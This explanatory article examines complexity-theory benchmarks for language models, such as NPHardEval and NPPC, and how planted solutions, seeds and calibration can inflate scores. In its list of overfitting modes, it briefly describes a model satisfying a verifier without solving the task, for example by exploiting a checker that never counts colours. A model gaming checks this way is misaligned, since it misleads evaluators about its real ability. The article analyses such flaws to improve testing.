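# Testing language model reasoning with problems from complexity theory, and the risk of overfitting to the tests

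## Complexity classes and the case for testing models with them

Computational complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. Researchers have begun to test language models, the programs behind chatbots, on the field's best-known problems, such as colouring graphs and planning routes. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *NPHardEval* (2023), an early benchmark based on these problems, has 900 questions on nine of them. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark, NPPC, which covers 25 problems.

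Problems from complexity theory are attractive for testing models because a program can write them and mark the answers without human help. But a good mark is hard to interpret. A model that colours graphs well may have a general method, or it may have learned something much narrower that happens to work on the graphs in the test. One small graph is enough to introduce most of the terms needed to distinguish these two cases.

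### Colouring five nodes

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which share an edge. Colouring a graph means giving every node a colour so that no two nodes sharing an edge have the same colour. For example, a graph might have five nodes, A to E, and seven edges. Four of the edges join A to each of the other nodes, and the remaining three link those nodes in a chain, B–D–E–C. "Are two colours enough for this graph?" is an instance, which is one concrete question. It belongs to the problem family "Given any graph, are two colours enough?"

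This graph cannot be coloured with two colours. If A is red, its neighbours B and D must both be blue, but they share an edge. Starting with blue would only swap the colours. The same method works on any graph. It colours one node, gives each neighbour the other colour, and continues outwards until every node is coloured or two neighbours have the same colour. If the graph has separate pieces, the method is repeated in each. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Two-colouring is therefore in P, the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size, such as n² or n³ for an input of size n.

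If three colours are now allowed, one method is to go through the nodes in alphabetical order and give each the first of red, green and blue that fits. A gets red and B gets green. C has no edge to B, so it gets green too. D gets blue. E now touches a red node, a green one and a blue one, so no colour is left for it. Changing D doesn't help, because blue was its only option. The mistake was at C. If C is blue instead, D can be blue and E green, which completes the colouring. There are 243 ways to assign three colours to five nodes, few enough to check by hand, and six of them work. With 40 nodes there are about 12 billion billion ways. Good algorithms skip nearly all of them, but no known algorithm runs in polynomial time on every graph.

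Checking a finished colouring takes only one pass over the edges, which means seven comparisons here and at most 780 for a graph of 40 nodes. The colouring is a witness (Yang and colleagues call it a certificate), a concrete solution that proves the answer is "yes". NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short witness that a program can check in polynomial time. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an idealised machine that could guess the witness and then check it. Every problem in P is also in NP.

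The definition requires short proofs only for "yes" answers. In the two-colour case, a "no" answer also has a short proof, since the triangle A, B, D shows that no colouring exists. For three colours, nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every uncolourable graph.

A reduction is a fast translation from one problem to another that keeps the answer the same. The three-colour question is easy to translate into a logic puzzle. The puzzle has 15 true-or-false statements, three for each node: "A is red", "A is green", "A is blue", and so on. Five conditions require each node to have at least one colour. Another 21 require, for each edge and each colour, that the two ends do not both have that colour. Any way of making all 26 conditions true gives a colouring, and any colouring makes them true. So a fast method for satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, would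 also be a fast method for three-colouring.

Every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, a result known as the Cook–Levin theorem. A problem that is in NP and has this property is called NP-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Three-colouring is also NP-complete, because satisfiability can be translated into it, though this takes a cleverer translation than the reverse. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. They all reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all the others.

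NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP but need not be in NP themselves. One example is finding the smallest number of colours needed for this graph. A three-colouring proves that three are enough, but not that two are too few. Here a triangle proves the second point, but larger graphs may have no short proof for a checker to verify. Yang and colleagues used only NP-complete problems for this reason, whereas *NPHardEval* includes three NP-hard ones.

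### Growth, worst cases and the open question

These classes all describe the worst case as inputs grow. A single graph or a finite list of graphs has no complexity class, because a table could store all the answers. A problem can be NP-complete even if its typical instances are easy. Fortnow remarks in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that people now rarely run into an instance they can't solve unless they go looking for one.

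An algorithm's running time can grow more slowly without making any practical difference, as an episode from October 2026 shows. Since 1999 many theorists had worked from the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the running time of every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each condition involves three variables, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, and Anthropic followed with its own paper, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential, though still faster than any polynomial. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* then used OpenAI's own parameters to show that the version attaining the paper's main bound is a plain exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses,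 far more than any computer could store. The result therefore didn't make 3-SAT easier at any size that could be used to test a model.

In early December 2026, whether P equals NP was still an open question, although AI systems had settled the Riemann hypothesis and proved a related result. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result shows that no formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. The permanent is a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, much like the determinant but without the minus signs. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result does not carry over to P and NP because such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computation, and the proof offers no technique for handling stronger computation.

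Specialists disagree about how soon a proof that P ≠ NP might come. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A week earlier, Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote that a proof now felt "not far" (Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*). They hardly differ on whether P ≠ NP is true. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gave it a probability of 96%, after lowering his estimate from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was disproved. Most computer scientists also lean toward P ≠ NP, according to Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*.

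Whether P equals NP matters little for a benchmark. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and P could differ from NP while existing programs do perfectly well on the cases people care about. Yang and colleagues describe NP-complete problems as "computationally intractable even with specialized tools". That is a fair description of how the known algorithms behave as inputs grow without limit, but it doesn't show that a problem on a 40-node graph is hard to solve.

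### Why these problems looked attractive

The people who turned to complexity theory were mostly trying to get away from benchmarks that stop working. One way a benchmark stops working is saturation, the point at which the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Yang and colleagues give two examples of the pace. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems in arithmetic, the best scores went from about 35% to 95% within three years. On SWE-bench, where the task is to repair faults in real software, they went from 7.0% to 64.6% in eight months. (The second figure still left some room at the top, but not much time.)

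The other problem is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Developers train models on a large share of the public web, so a benchmark posted there with its answers may end up in the training data. Some benchmark builders respond by continually adding new questions, as with the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, but somebody has to keep finding and vetting them.

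Graph colouring seems to avoid both problems. When models master graphs of 20 nodes, the tester can move to 40 or 400 without inventing a new kind of question. A generator, the program that produces the instances, can draw a practically unlimited number of new graphs. A verifier, the program that decides whether an answer is correct, can check a colouring automatically by going through the edges. This works even if nobody knows the answer in advance, or if the model finds a different colouring from the one the tester had in mind.

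The supply of fresh instances depends on their size. Five labelled nodes allow only 1,024 different graphs, or 34 if relabelled copies count as the same graph, and a model could plausibly have seen them all. With 40 nodes, the number of labelled graphs has 235 digits, so an accidental repeat is effectively impossible unless the generator is badly built. The easiest questions in such a benchmark, which are often the only ones that weaker models can answer, are therefore also the least protected against memorising.

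*NPHardEval* also argues that complexity classes, from P through NP-complete to NP-hard, provide a rigorous scale of difficulty for measuring reasoning. This seems to me the weakest part of the case.

A complexity class groups problems by how the work they require in the worst case grows with the size of the input, but a benchmark consists of particular instances. Graph colouring is NP-complete, yet colouring the five-node graph above by hand takes far less work than finding the shortest route through a network of a thousand nodes, which is a problem in P.

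### Five ways to overfit

Overfitting to a benchmark is a gain in score that does not carry over to the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. For a colouring benchmark that ability would be something like working out a valid colouring for any graph of reasonable size, however the question happens to be put. A model can fall short of that and still score well in at least five ways:

- It can memorise instances, and give back a colouring that its training data contained for that very graph.
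- It can learn the generator's distribution, which means habits that suit the graphs one program tends to draw and fail on graphs from elsewhere.
- It can use an artifact, a regularity left by the generator, prompt or verifier that gives answers away, as would happen if the generator always numbered the red nodes first.
- It can recognise textbook wording and recall the procedure that goes with it, then fail when the same graph turns up as a list of exams that must not clash.
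- It can satisfy the verifier without solving the task, for instance by giving five nodes five different colours when the program compares the ends of each edge but never counts the colours.

Generating new graphs for each test prevents memorisation, at least above the smallest sizes, but does little about other kinds of overfitting. *NPHardEval* proposes testing models at difficulty levels different from those of the worked examples they are given. A model that has learned an algorithm from the examples should cope with other levels of the same task, while one that only mimics them may fail. But graphs can differ in more than size, and a model that relies on patterns specific to one generator may well still succeed when the graphs grow from 20 nodes to 40, if the same program generates both.

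The distinction matters more now than when these benchmarks began because of how developers train reasoning models. These are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and early examples were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Developers commonly train them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model is rewarded if the answer passes.

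That method needs an endless supply of questions and a fast, reliable way to mark them, which a generator and a verifier provide. Yang and colleagues cite several groups that already train models on NP problems for these reasons. A model tested on a colouring benchmark may therefore have already trained extensively on graphs from a very similar program. Even if none of the test graphs appeared in training, and so there was no contamination, much of the model's score may still depend on patterns particular to that program's graphs.

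## Turning a problem family into a test

Turning a textbook problem into a test for language models involves choosing the problem families, writing a generator, deciding what counts as a harder instance, and wording the prompt. None of these steps is difficult, but each affects what the final score means.

### One vertex cover question, from parameters to prompt

A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge in a graph. If the edges are streets and the nodes are street corners, guards standing at the corners in a vertex cover can watch every street. The vertex cover problem is to decide, given a graph and a number k, whether the graph has a vertex cover of k nodes or fewer. It is NP-complete and is one of the 25 families in NPPC, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built.

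NPPC's generator takes two parameters for this family, the number of nodes and the size of the cover, which are 8 and 3 at difficulty level 2. NPPC guarantees that every instance has at least one solution. The simplest way to do that is to plant one, choosing the solution first and then building the instance around it. With nodes numbered 0 to 7, a program might choose 1, 4 and 6 as the cover. It can then use any edge with at least one end in that set, which allows 18 of the 28 possible edges. Drawing nine at random might give 0–1, 0–6, 1–3, 1–4, 2–4, 4–5, 4–7, 5–6 and 6–7.

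The planted nodes touch all nine edges. Two nodes could not cover them all, because the edges 1–3, 2–4 and 5–6 share no nodes, so each needs a different one. Even a graph this small can contain artifacts. If the program always wrote the planted node first, as in 1–0 and 4–2, a model could copy the cover from the first number of each pair. Nodes 1, 4 and 6 are also the three with the most edges in this graph, so choosing nodes by their number of edges would work too.

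The graph then goes into a template that NPPC uses for all 25 families. The prompt contains, in order, the problem's name and definition, a solved example, the new graph, and an instruction to reason step by step and give the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. A correct response would end with the list 1, 4, 6 in a field named "solution".

The prompt still defines the problem as deciding whether a small enough cover exists, but the answer is always yes because the generator makes only solvable graphs. The model has to return the cover itself. Yang and colleagues chose this format because a model can guess a yes-or-no answer without any reasoning. *NPHardEval* does mark some tasks as true or false, and acknowledges that lucky guesses may inflate the scores. NPPC's format, however, never tests whether a model can recognise an impossible instance.

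The solved example can also affect the result. At level 10, where graphs have 40 nodes and covers have 20, Yang and colleagues print part of a failed attempt by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model repeatedly returned to the 20 nodes in the example's solution and suggested the new graph might follow a similar pattern.

### Four designs

*NPHardEval* set the pattern in 2023, and NPPC followed in 2025. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses a single kind of logic puzzle, while *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) uses 44 tasks that range from adding up lists of numbers to Sudoku.

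| Benchmark | Problem families | Supply of questions | How the builders set difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NPHardEval* | Three in P, three NP-complete, three NP-hard | Sets of 900, with a new set promised every month | Ten levels of increasing size |
| NPPC, by Yang and colleagues | 25 NP-complete problems | Generated on demand; 90 per level in the published tests | Parameters chosen by hand, then calibrated on two models |
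| ZebraLogic, by Lin and colleagues | One kind of logic puzzle | 1,000 fixed puzzles, 40 for each of 25 grid sizes | Number of possible grids, and the work a solver has to do |
| BeyondBench, by Srivastava and colleagues | 44 tasks in three suites | Generated on demand | Kind of task, then size, within the model's output limit |

Yang and colleagues require a benchmark to scale in four ways. Three of these also make graph colouring attractive: harder questions as models improve (complexity), an unlimited supply of new ones (instances), and automatic checking that takes little computation at any size (oversight). The fourth, coverage, means the problems should represent practical work such as routing and scheduling, rather than one kind of puzzle.

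To add a problem family to NPPC, a researcher writes two functions, a description for the prompt, and a list of levels. The first function takes parameters, such as the number of variables and clauses (conditions in the formula) for 3-SAT, and returns an instance. The second takes an instance and an answer, and returns a verdict with a reason, such as that a route is too long.

In NPPC's own comparison, only NPPC meets all four requirements. Srivastava and colleagues use a different checklist, and in their comparison only BeyondBench meets every item. NPPC says that *NPHardEval* does not scale in complexity, while BeyondBench says that it has scalable difficulty. BeyondBench's assessment looks fairer, because the *NPHardEval* team made questions at levels 11 to 20, beyond its ten standard levels, for one of its experiments.

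### Choosing the families

The nine tasks in *NPHardEval* come from three complexity classes. The P tasks are searching a sorted list, finding the shortest path through a network, and counting the edits needed to turn one string into another. The NP-complete tasks are the knapsack problem and the yes-or-no versions of graph colouring and the travelling salesman problem, which involves planning a short round trip through a set of cities. The NP-hard tasks are the optimisation versions of those last two, along with a meeting-scheduling problem.

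It is hard to see why the benchmark leaves out 3-SAT as "math-intensive", since 3-SAT needs no arithmetic and two of the included problems, planning a round trip and packing a knapsack, involve adding numbers. The benchmark also leaves out the problem of sending the most flow through a network, because most open-source models could not give answers in the right format, so the choice of families partly reflects what models could do in 2023.

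The class labels are loose as well. The sample prompt for the NP-hard version of graph colouring never asks for the smallest number of colours. It offers four colours for a six-node graph that needs only two. No node in that graph has more than two neighbours, so three colours would be enough for someone who coloured the nodes in any order without looking ahead. (GPT-4 Turbo's printed answer is wrong all the same, since it gives nodes 1 and 6 the same colour although they share an edge.)

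BeyondBench has a similar problem. Srivastava and colleagues label their whole hard suite NP-complete, including the Tower of Hanoi and the problem of finding the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations. The matrix problem is in P, and they check its answers with the standard polynomial-time method. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, has a simple known procedure, and its solution is long only because n disks take 2^n − 1 moves.

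Yang and colleagues avoid this mixture by keeping only NP-complete problems. They exclude problems in P because a model that can run code could run the known algorithm. But such a model could also solve some of the questions they kept by running code. To find a cover of 20 nodes in a graph of 40, a short program can take any uncovered edge and try adding one end to the cover, then the other. It makes at most 20 such choices in a row, so there are at most about a million combinations, which a computer can try very quickly.

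NPPC leaves out NP-hard problems because a program can't always check the answers quickly. Finding the smallest vertex cover raises the same difficulty as finding the smallest number of colours. Rewording the problem usually solves this. An answer to "Find a cover of at most 20 nodes" is easy to check, and the yes-or-no question behind it is in NP. Yang and colleagues draw the same contrast in an appendix, and several of their 25 families are optimisation problems with a target number added, such as the travelling salesman problem and minimum sum of squares. So NPPC mostly excludes a way of asking the question, rather than the problems themselves. Little is lost, because a solver that always answered the yes-or-no question correctly could find the size of the smallest cover of a 40-node graph in at most six questions, by halving the range each time.

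A test can even ask for the optimum directly if the generator knows it. A program could divide 40 nodes into 20 pairs and join each pair by an edge. Every cover then needs at least one node from each pair, so it needs at least 20 nodes. If the program plants a cover with exactly one node from each pair and adds only edges that this cover touches, the minimum is 20. Checking an answer takes one pass over the edges and a count of the nodes. *Benchmarks with Hidden Optimum Solutions* describes a more elaborate generator that hides a known optimum in this way for set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element.

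That only helps with instances the tester builds. Nobody may know the optimum for a large graph taken from a real delivery network, so the objection to NP-hard problems still applies there. It also applies to NP-hard problems whose yes-or-no versions lie outside NP.

The coverage requirement has a weaker basis. Yang and colleagues call NP-complete problems a universal framework because every problem in NP reduces to them. But they also argue that 3-SAT alone would not make a good benchmark, because translating other problems into 3-SAT makes them longer and loses their structure. If a translated problem is no longer the same test, reductions give no reason to expect skill on these 25 families to carry over to a 26th, and experiments would have to show whether it does.

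### Keeping the questions fresh

The main defence against memorising in *NPHardEval* was the monthly refresh. Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard, described the questions as "updated monthly" in its launch post, but its records suggest that the updates soon stopped. In November 2024, the latest change to the results data was still dated 19 January. In March 2025, the leaderboard's main code had not changed for about a year, and in May 2025 the newest entry in its scripts folder was from 13 January 2024. The question files are in a separate GitHub repository, so someone may have written new questions without leaving a trace in these records. But a monthly refresh with new results would have changed the results data.

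After generating 900 questions for a refresh, somebody also has to test all the models again, or the leaderboard will mix scores from different question sets. For comparison, evaluating OpenAI's o3-mini once on NPPC cost Yang and colleagues about $522.

NPPC and BeyondBench replace the schedule with a program that anyone can run at any time. At the lowest settings, though, the program may have very few different problems to generate. In NPPC's partition problem, the task is to split a list of positive whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At level 1 the list has two numbers, neither larger than 1, so the only possible problem is to split 1 and 1.

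Srivastava and colleagues put a figure on their supply, more than 10^15 possible instances for each task. If a model had trained on 10^12 questions, the chance that a new one would match any of them would then be below one in a thousand. But the figure counts combinations of parameters and random seeds, and different combinations can produce the same question. (A random seed is the number that starts off a program's random choices.)

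The N-queens puzzle, for example, asks for a way to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. Unless the generator adds extra constraints, there is only one question for each board size, so BeyondBench's nine sizes would give nine questions however many seeds there were. Extra constraints make the number much higher, but Srivastava and colleagues claim only more than 10^12 instances for N-queens and satisfiability. Their summary of the hard suite, however, gives more than 10^30 per task. With 10^12 instances, their argument guarantees almost nothing, since a trillion training questions could in principle include nearly all of them.

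Reused seeds are a more realistic risk than accidental repeats. Srivastava and colleagues used seed 42 throughout, and Yang and colleagues used 42, 53 and 64. The same code with the same seed should produce the same questions, so anyone who generates training data with the public programs and a popular seed such as 42 could end up training on the test questions. Testers could prevent this by drawing a new seed for each evaluation and keeping it secret until all the models have answered.

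Srivastava and colleagues claim only that their benchmark protects against memorised answers. They regard learning a general strategy from similar problems as what it should measure. That is reasonable if the strategy works on any graph, but less so if it works only on graphs from their generator.

### Setting the difficulty

The simplest way to make questions harder is to make them bigger. In *NPHardEval*, the yes-or-no version of graph colouring starts with 6 nodes and 6 edges, and each further level adds one node and two edges, up to 15 nodes and 24 edges. Levels like these are easy to understand, but level 5 of one task may not be as hard as level 5 of another.

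Yang and colleagues first choose parameters by hand, for instance by increasing the number of variables and clauses in 3-SAT. They then run models on the questions and adjust the scale so that the success rate is above 90% at level 1 and below 10% at level 10. They name DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o as the models for this step.

An obvious objection is that this is circular, because if the builders choose the hard levels based on what models fail, it's no discovery that models fail them. They reply that they rely on human judgement to decide what makes a problem harder, and use model results in only two minor ways. They use them to order similar settings, since nobody can say in advance whether five variables with four clauses are harder than four variables with five, and to keep the range useful by avoiding settings where every model scores 0% or 100%. They also describe the calibration as an after-the-fact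 check that doesn't affect which problems the generator produces.

That last claim doesn't fit with the rest, because choosing which settings to keep determines which problems are generated. For example, the shortest common superstring problem asks for a short string that contains all the strings on a list. Yang and colleagues stopped raising its difficulty at level 10 because the other models were already failing, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet still solved more than half of the questions at that level.

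The circularity does little harm when ranking models, since they all face the same levels. It matters much more for the headline result, that NPPC brings advanced models below 10%, because the builders set the scale so that roughly this would happen. They could have avoided the problem by calibrating on some models and reporting results only for others.

Calibration also ties the levels to the models of a particular time. NPPC's level 10 is roughly where the models of early 2025 stopped solving the problems. That means 40 nodes for vertex cover but only 8 for bandwidth, the problem of arranging nodes in a row so that no edge joins two more than k places apart. Difficulty is uneven at level 1 too. The bandwidth problem there has three nodes and k is 2, so every order is correct, and the question tests only whether the model can write down a list.

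ZebraLogic instead uses a conventional solver to measure difficulty. Its puzzles describe a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, favourite drink, hobby and so on, with clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house". To make a puzzle, Lin and colleagues fill in a grid at random and generate all the clues that are true of it. Their program then removes clues one at a time, using a SAT solver to check that the original grid is still the only solution. It stops when removing any other clue would allow a second solution.

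A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M possible grids, where N! is the number of ways to put N things in order. Three houses with four attributes give 1,296 grids, and four houses with three attributes give 13,824. The largest puzzles, with six of each, have about 10^17. But puzzles of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on the clues. So Lin and colleagues also run Z3, a widely used solver, 32 times on each puzzle and average the number of conflicts. A conflict is a point where the solver reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction from one clue to the next.

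Yang and colleagues decided against using solvers such as Z3 because, they argue, a solver searches systematically while a language model relies on learned patterns, so what is hard for one may be easy for the other. This is a good reason not to treat the number of conflicts as a measure of how hard a puzzle is for a model, but it is a poor reason to calibrate on models. Conflicts give a scale that doesn't depend on how any language model performs, so a drop in accuracy as conflicts rise is a finding about the models. The scale does depend on the choice of solver and on how the clues are translated for it, and averaging 32 runs doesn't remove this dependence.

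BeyondBench also limits the size of a problem by how much a model can write. For the Tower of Hanoi, Srivastava and colleagues allow about 12 tokens, or word fragments, per move, so eight disks, which take 255 moves, need about 3,060 tokens. If they expect a question to need more than 85% of a model's output limit, they repeatedly cut the question's size by a fifth until it fits. This prevents models from failing just because they run out of space. But a model with a higher limit may get larger problems, so two models with the same score may have answered questions of different sizes.

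## Easy instances of hard problems

A problem is NP-complete because of its hardest instances, which a random generator may almost never produce. In 3-SAT, each clause contains three literals (variables or their negations), at least one of which must be true. With 80 variables and 80 clauses, someone could deliberately write 64 of the clauses using only 15 of the variables, and draw the other 16 clauses from the remaining 65. Those 64 clauses would form a small but awkward puzzle. A program that picks the variables for each clause at random will practically never do this, and a patient person could solve most of the formulas it produces with pencil and paper.

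If all these numbers grow a hundredfold, the crowded part has 1,500 variables, too many to try every combination, but the typical random formula is still easy. Complexity classes describe worst-case hardness, which depends on the crowded formulas, while a benchmark score depends on typical hardness, the work needed to solve the formulas the generator usually produces.

### The ratio of clauses to variables

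Random 3-SAT is the standard setting for studying typical hardness. For each clause, a program picks three different variables at random and negates each with probability one half. Hardness depends mostly on the ratio of clauses to variables. Each clause rules out one in eight assignments, because it fails only when all three of its literals are false. A given assignment therefore satisfies m random clauses with probability (7/8)^m. Since n variables have 2^n assignments, a formula has 2^n × (7/8)^m solutions on average. This average drops below one when the ratio passes about 5.19, so large formulas beyond that point almost never have a solution.

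Solutions actually disappear earlier, at a ratio of about 4.267. Between the two values, nearly all formulas have no solutions, but a few have so many that they keep the average up. Below 4.267, almost every large formula has a solution. The change gets more abrupt as formulas grow, and researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues used this transition to test language models in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025). They trace the observation to a 1991 paper by Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, "Where the really hard problems are". Their later sources for the figure of 4.267 include a 2006 calculation by Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina that used a method from statistical physics.

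The title of the 1991 paper refers to a peak in running times near the transition. When Hazra and colleagues ran MiniSAT, a conventional solver, across the range of ratios, its average time rose sharply to a peak there. Solvers of this type set one variable, work out what follows, and back up when they reach a contradiction. If there are few clauses, almost any series of choices leads to a solution. If there are very many, a wrong choice soon produces a contradiction, and the solver can rule out large groups of assignments at once. Near a ratio of 4.267, solutions are scarce, but a wrong choice may not produce a contradiction until the solver has set many more variables.

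People who test solvers have long known to use formulas from the transition region. SATLIB's *Benchmark Problems*, a public collection, includes random 3-SAT formulas from this region, among them a set with 20 variables and 91 clauses. These have 4.55 clauses per variable, because the transition occurs at a slightly higher ratio in small formulas. A random formula of this size has five or six solutions on average, out of about a million assignments.

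A formula's difficulty depends on how it was generated as well as on its ratio of clauses to variables. Escamocher, O'Sullivan and Prestwich (2020) compared two programs that build 3-SAT formulas in more deliberate ways than independent random draws. One of them, No-Triangle CNF, produced its hardest formulas when there were many clauses, but the other produced easy formulas with the same numbers of variables and clauses.

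### Eighty variables and eighty clauses

NPPC's 3-SAT formulas are far from the transition. They have 5 variables and 5 clauses at level 1, 30 of each at level 5, and 80 of each at level 10. The ratio of clauses to variables is 1 at every level. A formula with 80 variables would need about 341 clauses to reach the transition. Yang and colleagues mention constraint density, which for 3-SAT means this ratio, as something experts can adjust when setting the levels, but for 3-SAT they changed only the size.

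They don't report how well simple methods solve these formulas, but the settings allow a rough estimate. A random formula with 80 variables and 80 clauses has on average about 28 billion billion solutions. About one in 44,000 random assignments satisfies it, so a computer guessing at random would usually find a solution in well under a second.

Someone working by hand could use the pure-literal rule. If a variable appears in the formula with only one sign, always negated or never negated, setting it to match that sign can't do any harm. Every clause that contains it is then true, and it appears nowhere else. Take these four clauses:

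- A or B or not-C
- not-B or C or D
- A or not-D or E
- B or not-C or not-E

A is the only variable that always appears with the same sign. It is never negated, so the solver sets it to true, which satisfies the first and third clauses and removes them. In the two remaining clauses, D is never negated and E always is, so the solver sets D to true and E to false. This satisfies the formula whatever the values of B and C. The solver never has to guess or undo a choice.

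The 80 clauses of a level-10 formula contain 240 literals, so each of the 80 variables appears three times on average, 1.5 times with each sign. In a random formula, the chance that a variable never appears unnegated is about e^−1.5, or 22%, and the chance that it never appears negated is the same. These two groups overlap in the 5% of variables that don't appear at all, so together they include a little under 40% of the variables. The first pass therefore settles about 31 of the 80.

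Crossing out clauses leaves more variables with only one sign. To follow this through, let r be the ratio of clauses to variables, and let x be the chance that a literal in a remaining clause is not pure, meaning that its opposite still appears somewhere. The opposite starts out in 1.5r clauses on average. Each of those clauses is still there only if its other two literals were not pure on the previous pass, which has probability x². The new value of x is therefore 1 − e^(−1.5rx²). (This treats the clauses around each variable as independent, which is accurate for large random formulas and close enough at 80 variables.)

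With r = 1, x starts at 1 and falls to 0.78, 0.60, 0.41, 0.23 and 0.07. A clause remains only if none of its three literals is pure, so the share of clauses left is x³. Of the 80 clauses, about 38 remain after the first pass, 17 after the second, 6 after the third and 1 after the fourth. A small group of clauses may occasionally remain, but trial and error on a few variables would solve it.

The same equation shows that the rule stops working above a ratio of about 1.64. Up to that ratio, x always falls to zero. Just above it, x stops falling at about 0.72, which leaves more than a third of the clauses no matter how many times the rule is repeated. At a ratio of 4.267, the first pass would settle only about one variable in 300.

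Most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested in early 2025 failed nearly all of the level-10 formulas, even though solving them doesn't require a long search. A model working in text has to keep track of 240 literals over several passes without error. That may well be beyond it, but a long addition problem would test the same ability.

NPPC's partition problem is easy for a different reason. Its level-10 lists have 65 numbers, none above 650. If the numbers are spread evenly over that range and their total is even, there are several million billion ways to split them into two groups with equal sums. A program can also find one without searching through the splits. It goes through the numbers one at a time, keeping a table of every total that some selection of them can reach. No total can exceed 42,250, so this takes fewer than three million steps. Partition is NP-complete because the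 numbers in an instance may have so many digits that the table becomes impossibly large. NPPC's numbers have at most three digits, which is far too few for that to happen.

### What a planted solution gives away

These 3-SAT figures apply to formulas whose clauses are drawn entirely at random, whereas NPPC guarantees that every formula has a solution. Yang and colleagues write that the generation process ensures this but don't describe how. One way to plant a solution is to pick an assignment first, then draw random clauses and discard any that the assignment doesn't satisfy.

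Planting a solution this way biases the signs toward the secret assignment. The program discards one of the eight ways to put signs on three variables, the one that disagrees with the assignment on all three. In the remaining seven, each variable has the planted sign four times and the opposite sign three times. At a ratio of 1, this raises the share of variables that the first pure-literal pass settles from just under 40% to just over. Other planting methods may bias the signs more, but a bias in either direction can only increase that share, because a variable is most likely to appear with both signs when they are equally common. NPPC's formulas should therefore be at least as easy as the calculation suggests, if its generator otherwise draws clauses at random.

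The trace matters more when there are more clauses. At the transition, the average variable appears almost 13 times, about 7.3 times with the planted sign and 5.5 times with the other. Giving each variable its more frequent sign would match the planted assignment on roughly 70% of the variables. A model that learned this rule in training would have an advantage on every formula from the same generator, but not on formulas without a planted solution.

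One way to avoid the tilt is for the program to also throw away clauses that agree with the secret assignment in all three places. Each sign is then equally common, and the opposite of the secret assignment becomes a second solution. Another way is to plant no assignment, draw formulas at random, and use a solver to keep only those with a solution. SATLIB labels its random sets "unforced filtered", the usual description of this approach.

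Filtering is practical only if a reasonable share of instances have solutions. NPPC's level-10 graphs for three-colouring have 30 nodes and 80 edges, and the expected number of colourings implies that at most about 2% of random graphs of that size can be three-coloured. Filtering would therefore discard at least about 49 graphs for each one kept. These graphs are very tightly constrained, unlike the loosely constrained 3-SAT formulas at the same level.

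Planting is even easier to spot in the clique problem, where the task is to find k nodes all joined to one another. In NPPC, the clique has 13 of the graph's 26 nodes at level 10, and exactly half the nodes at all other levels too. Suppose a program plants the clique and then joins each remaining pair of nodes with a probability of one half. Each clique member has 12 edges to other members and, on average, 6.5 to the rest of the graph, or 18.5 in total, while the other nodes average 12.5. Without planting, the largest clique in such a graph would usually have only six or seven nodes.

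Sorting the nodes by their number of edges therefore puts most of the clique at the top. A few outsiders may land among the lower members by chance, but going down the list and keeping each node that has edges to all the nodes kept so far should usually recover the whole clique, with no backtracking. The method works even better in larger graphs, because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to the size of the clique, while the random variation grows only with the square root of the number of nodes in the graph.

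How well this works on NPPC depends on how its generator places the remaining edges, but no generator can completely hide a clique that covers half the graph. An edge between a clique member and an outsider adds one to each half's total edge count, so only edges inside the halves can make the totals differ. The clique already has every possible internal edge, so its members must have more edges on average than the other nodes, unless those nodes also form a clique. NPPC's independent-set problem, which asks for a set of nodes with no edges between them, also uses half the graph, and there the hidden nodes must have fewer edges on average.

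Smaller cliques would be much harder to spot. A clique of 7 in the same random graph of 26 nodes would raise its members' average number of edges by only 3, little more than the ordinary variation from node to node. It would also stand out less because cliques of 6 are common in such graphs. A larger k makes the answer longer, but past a certain size it also makes the clique easier to find.

### Testing models across the transition

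If size is a poor guide to difficulty, researchers can instead vary the ratio of clauses to variables and see where models fail, as Hazra and colleagues did. They generated 60,000 formulas with three to ten variables and ratios from 1 to 11, then tested models on about 5,000 of them, chosen at random. They used MiniSAT to determine which formulas had a solution and a second program to count the solutions.

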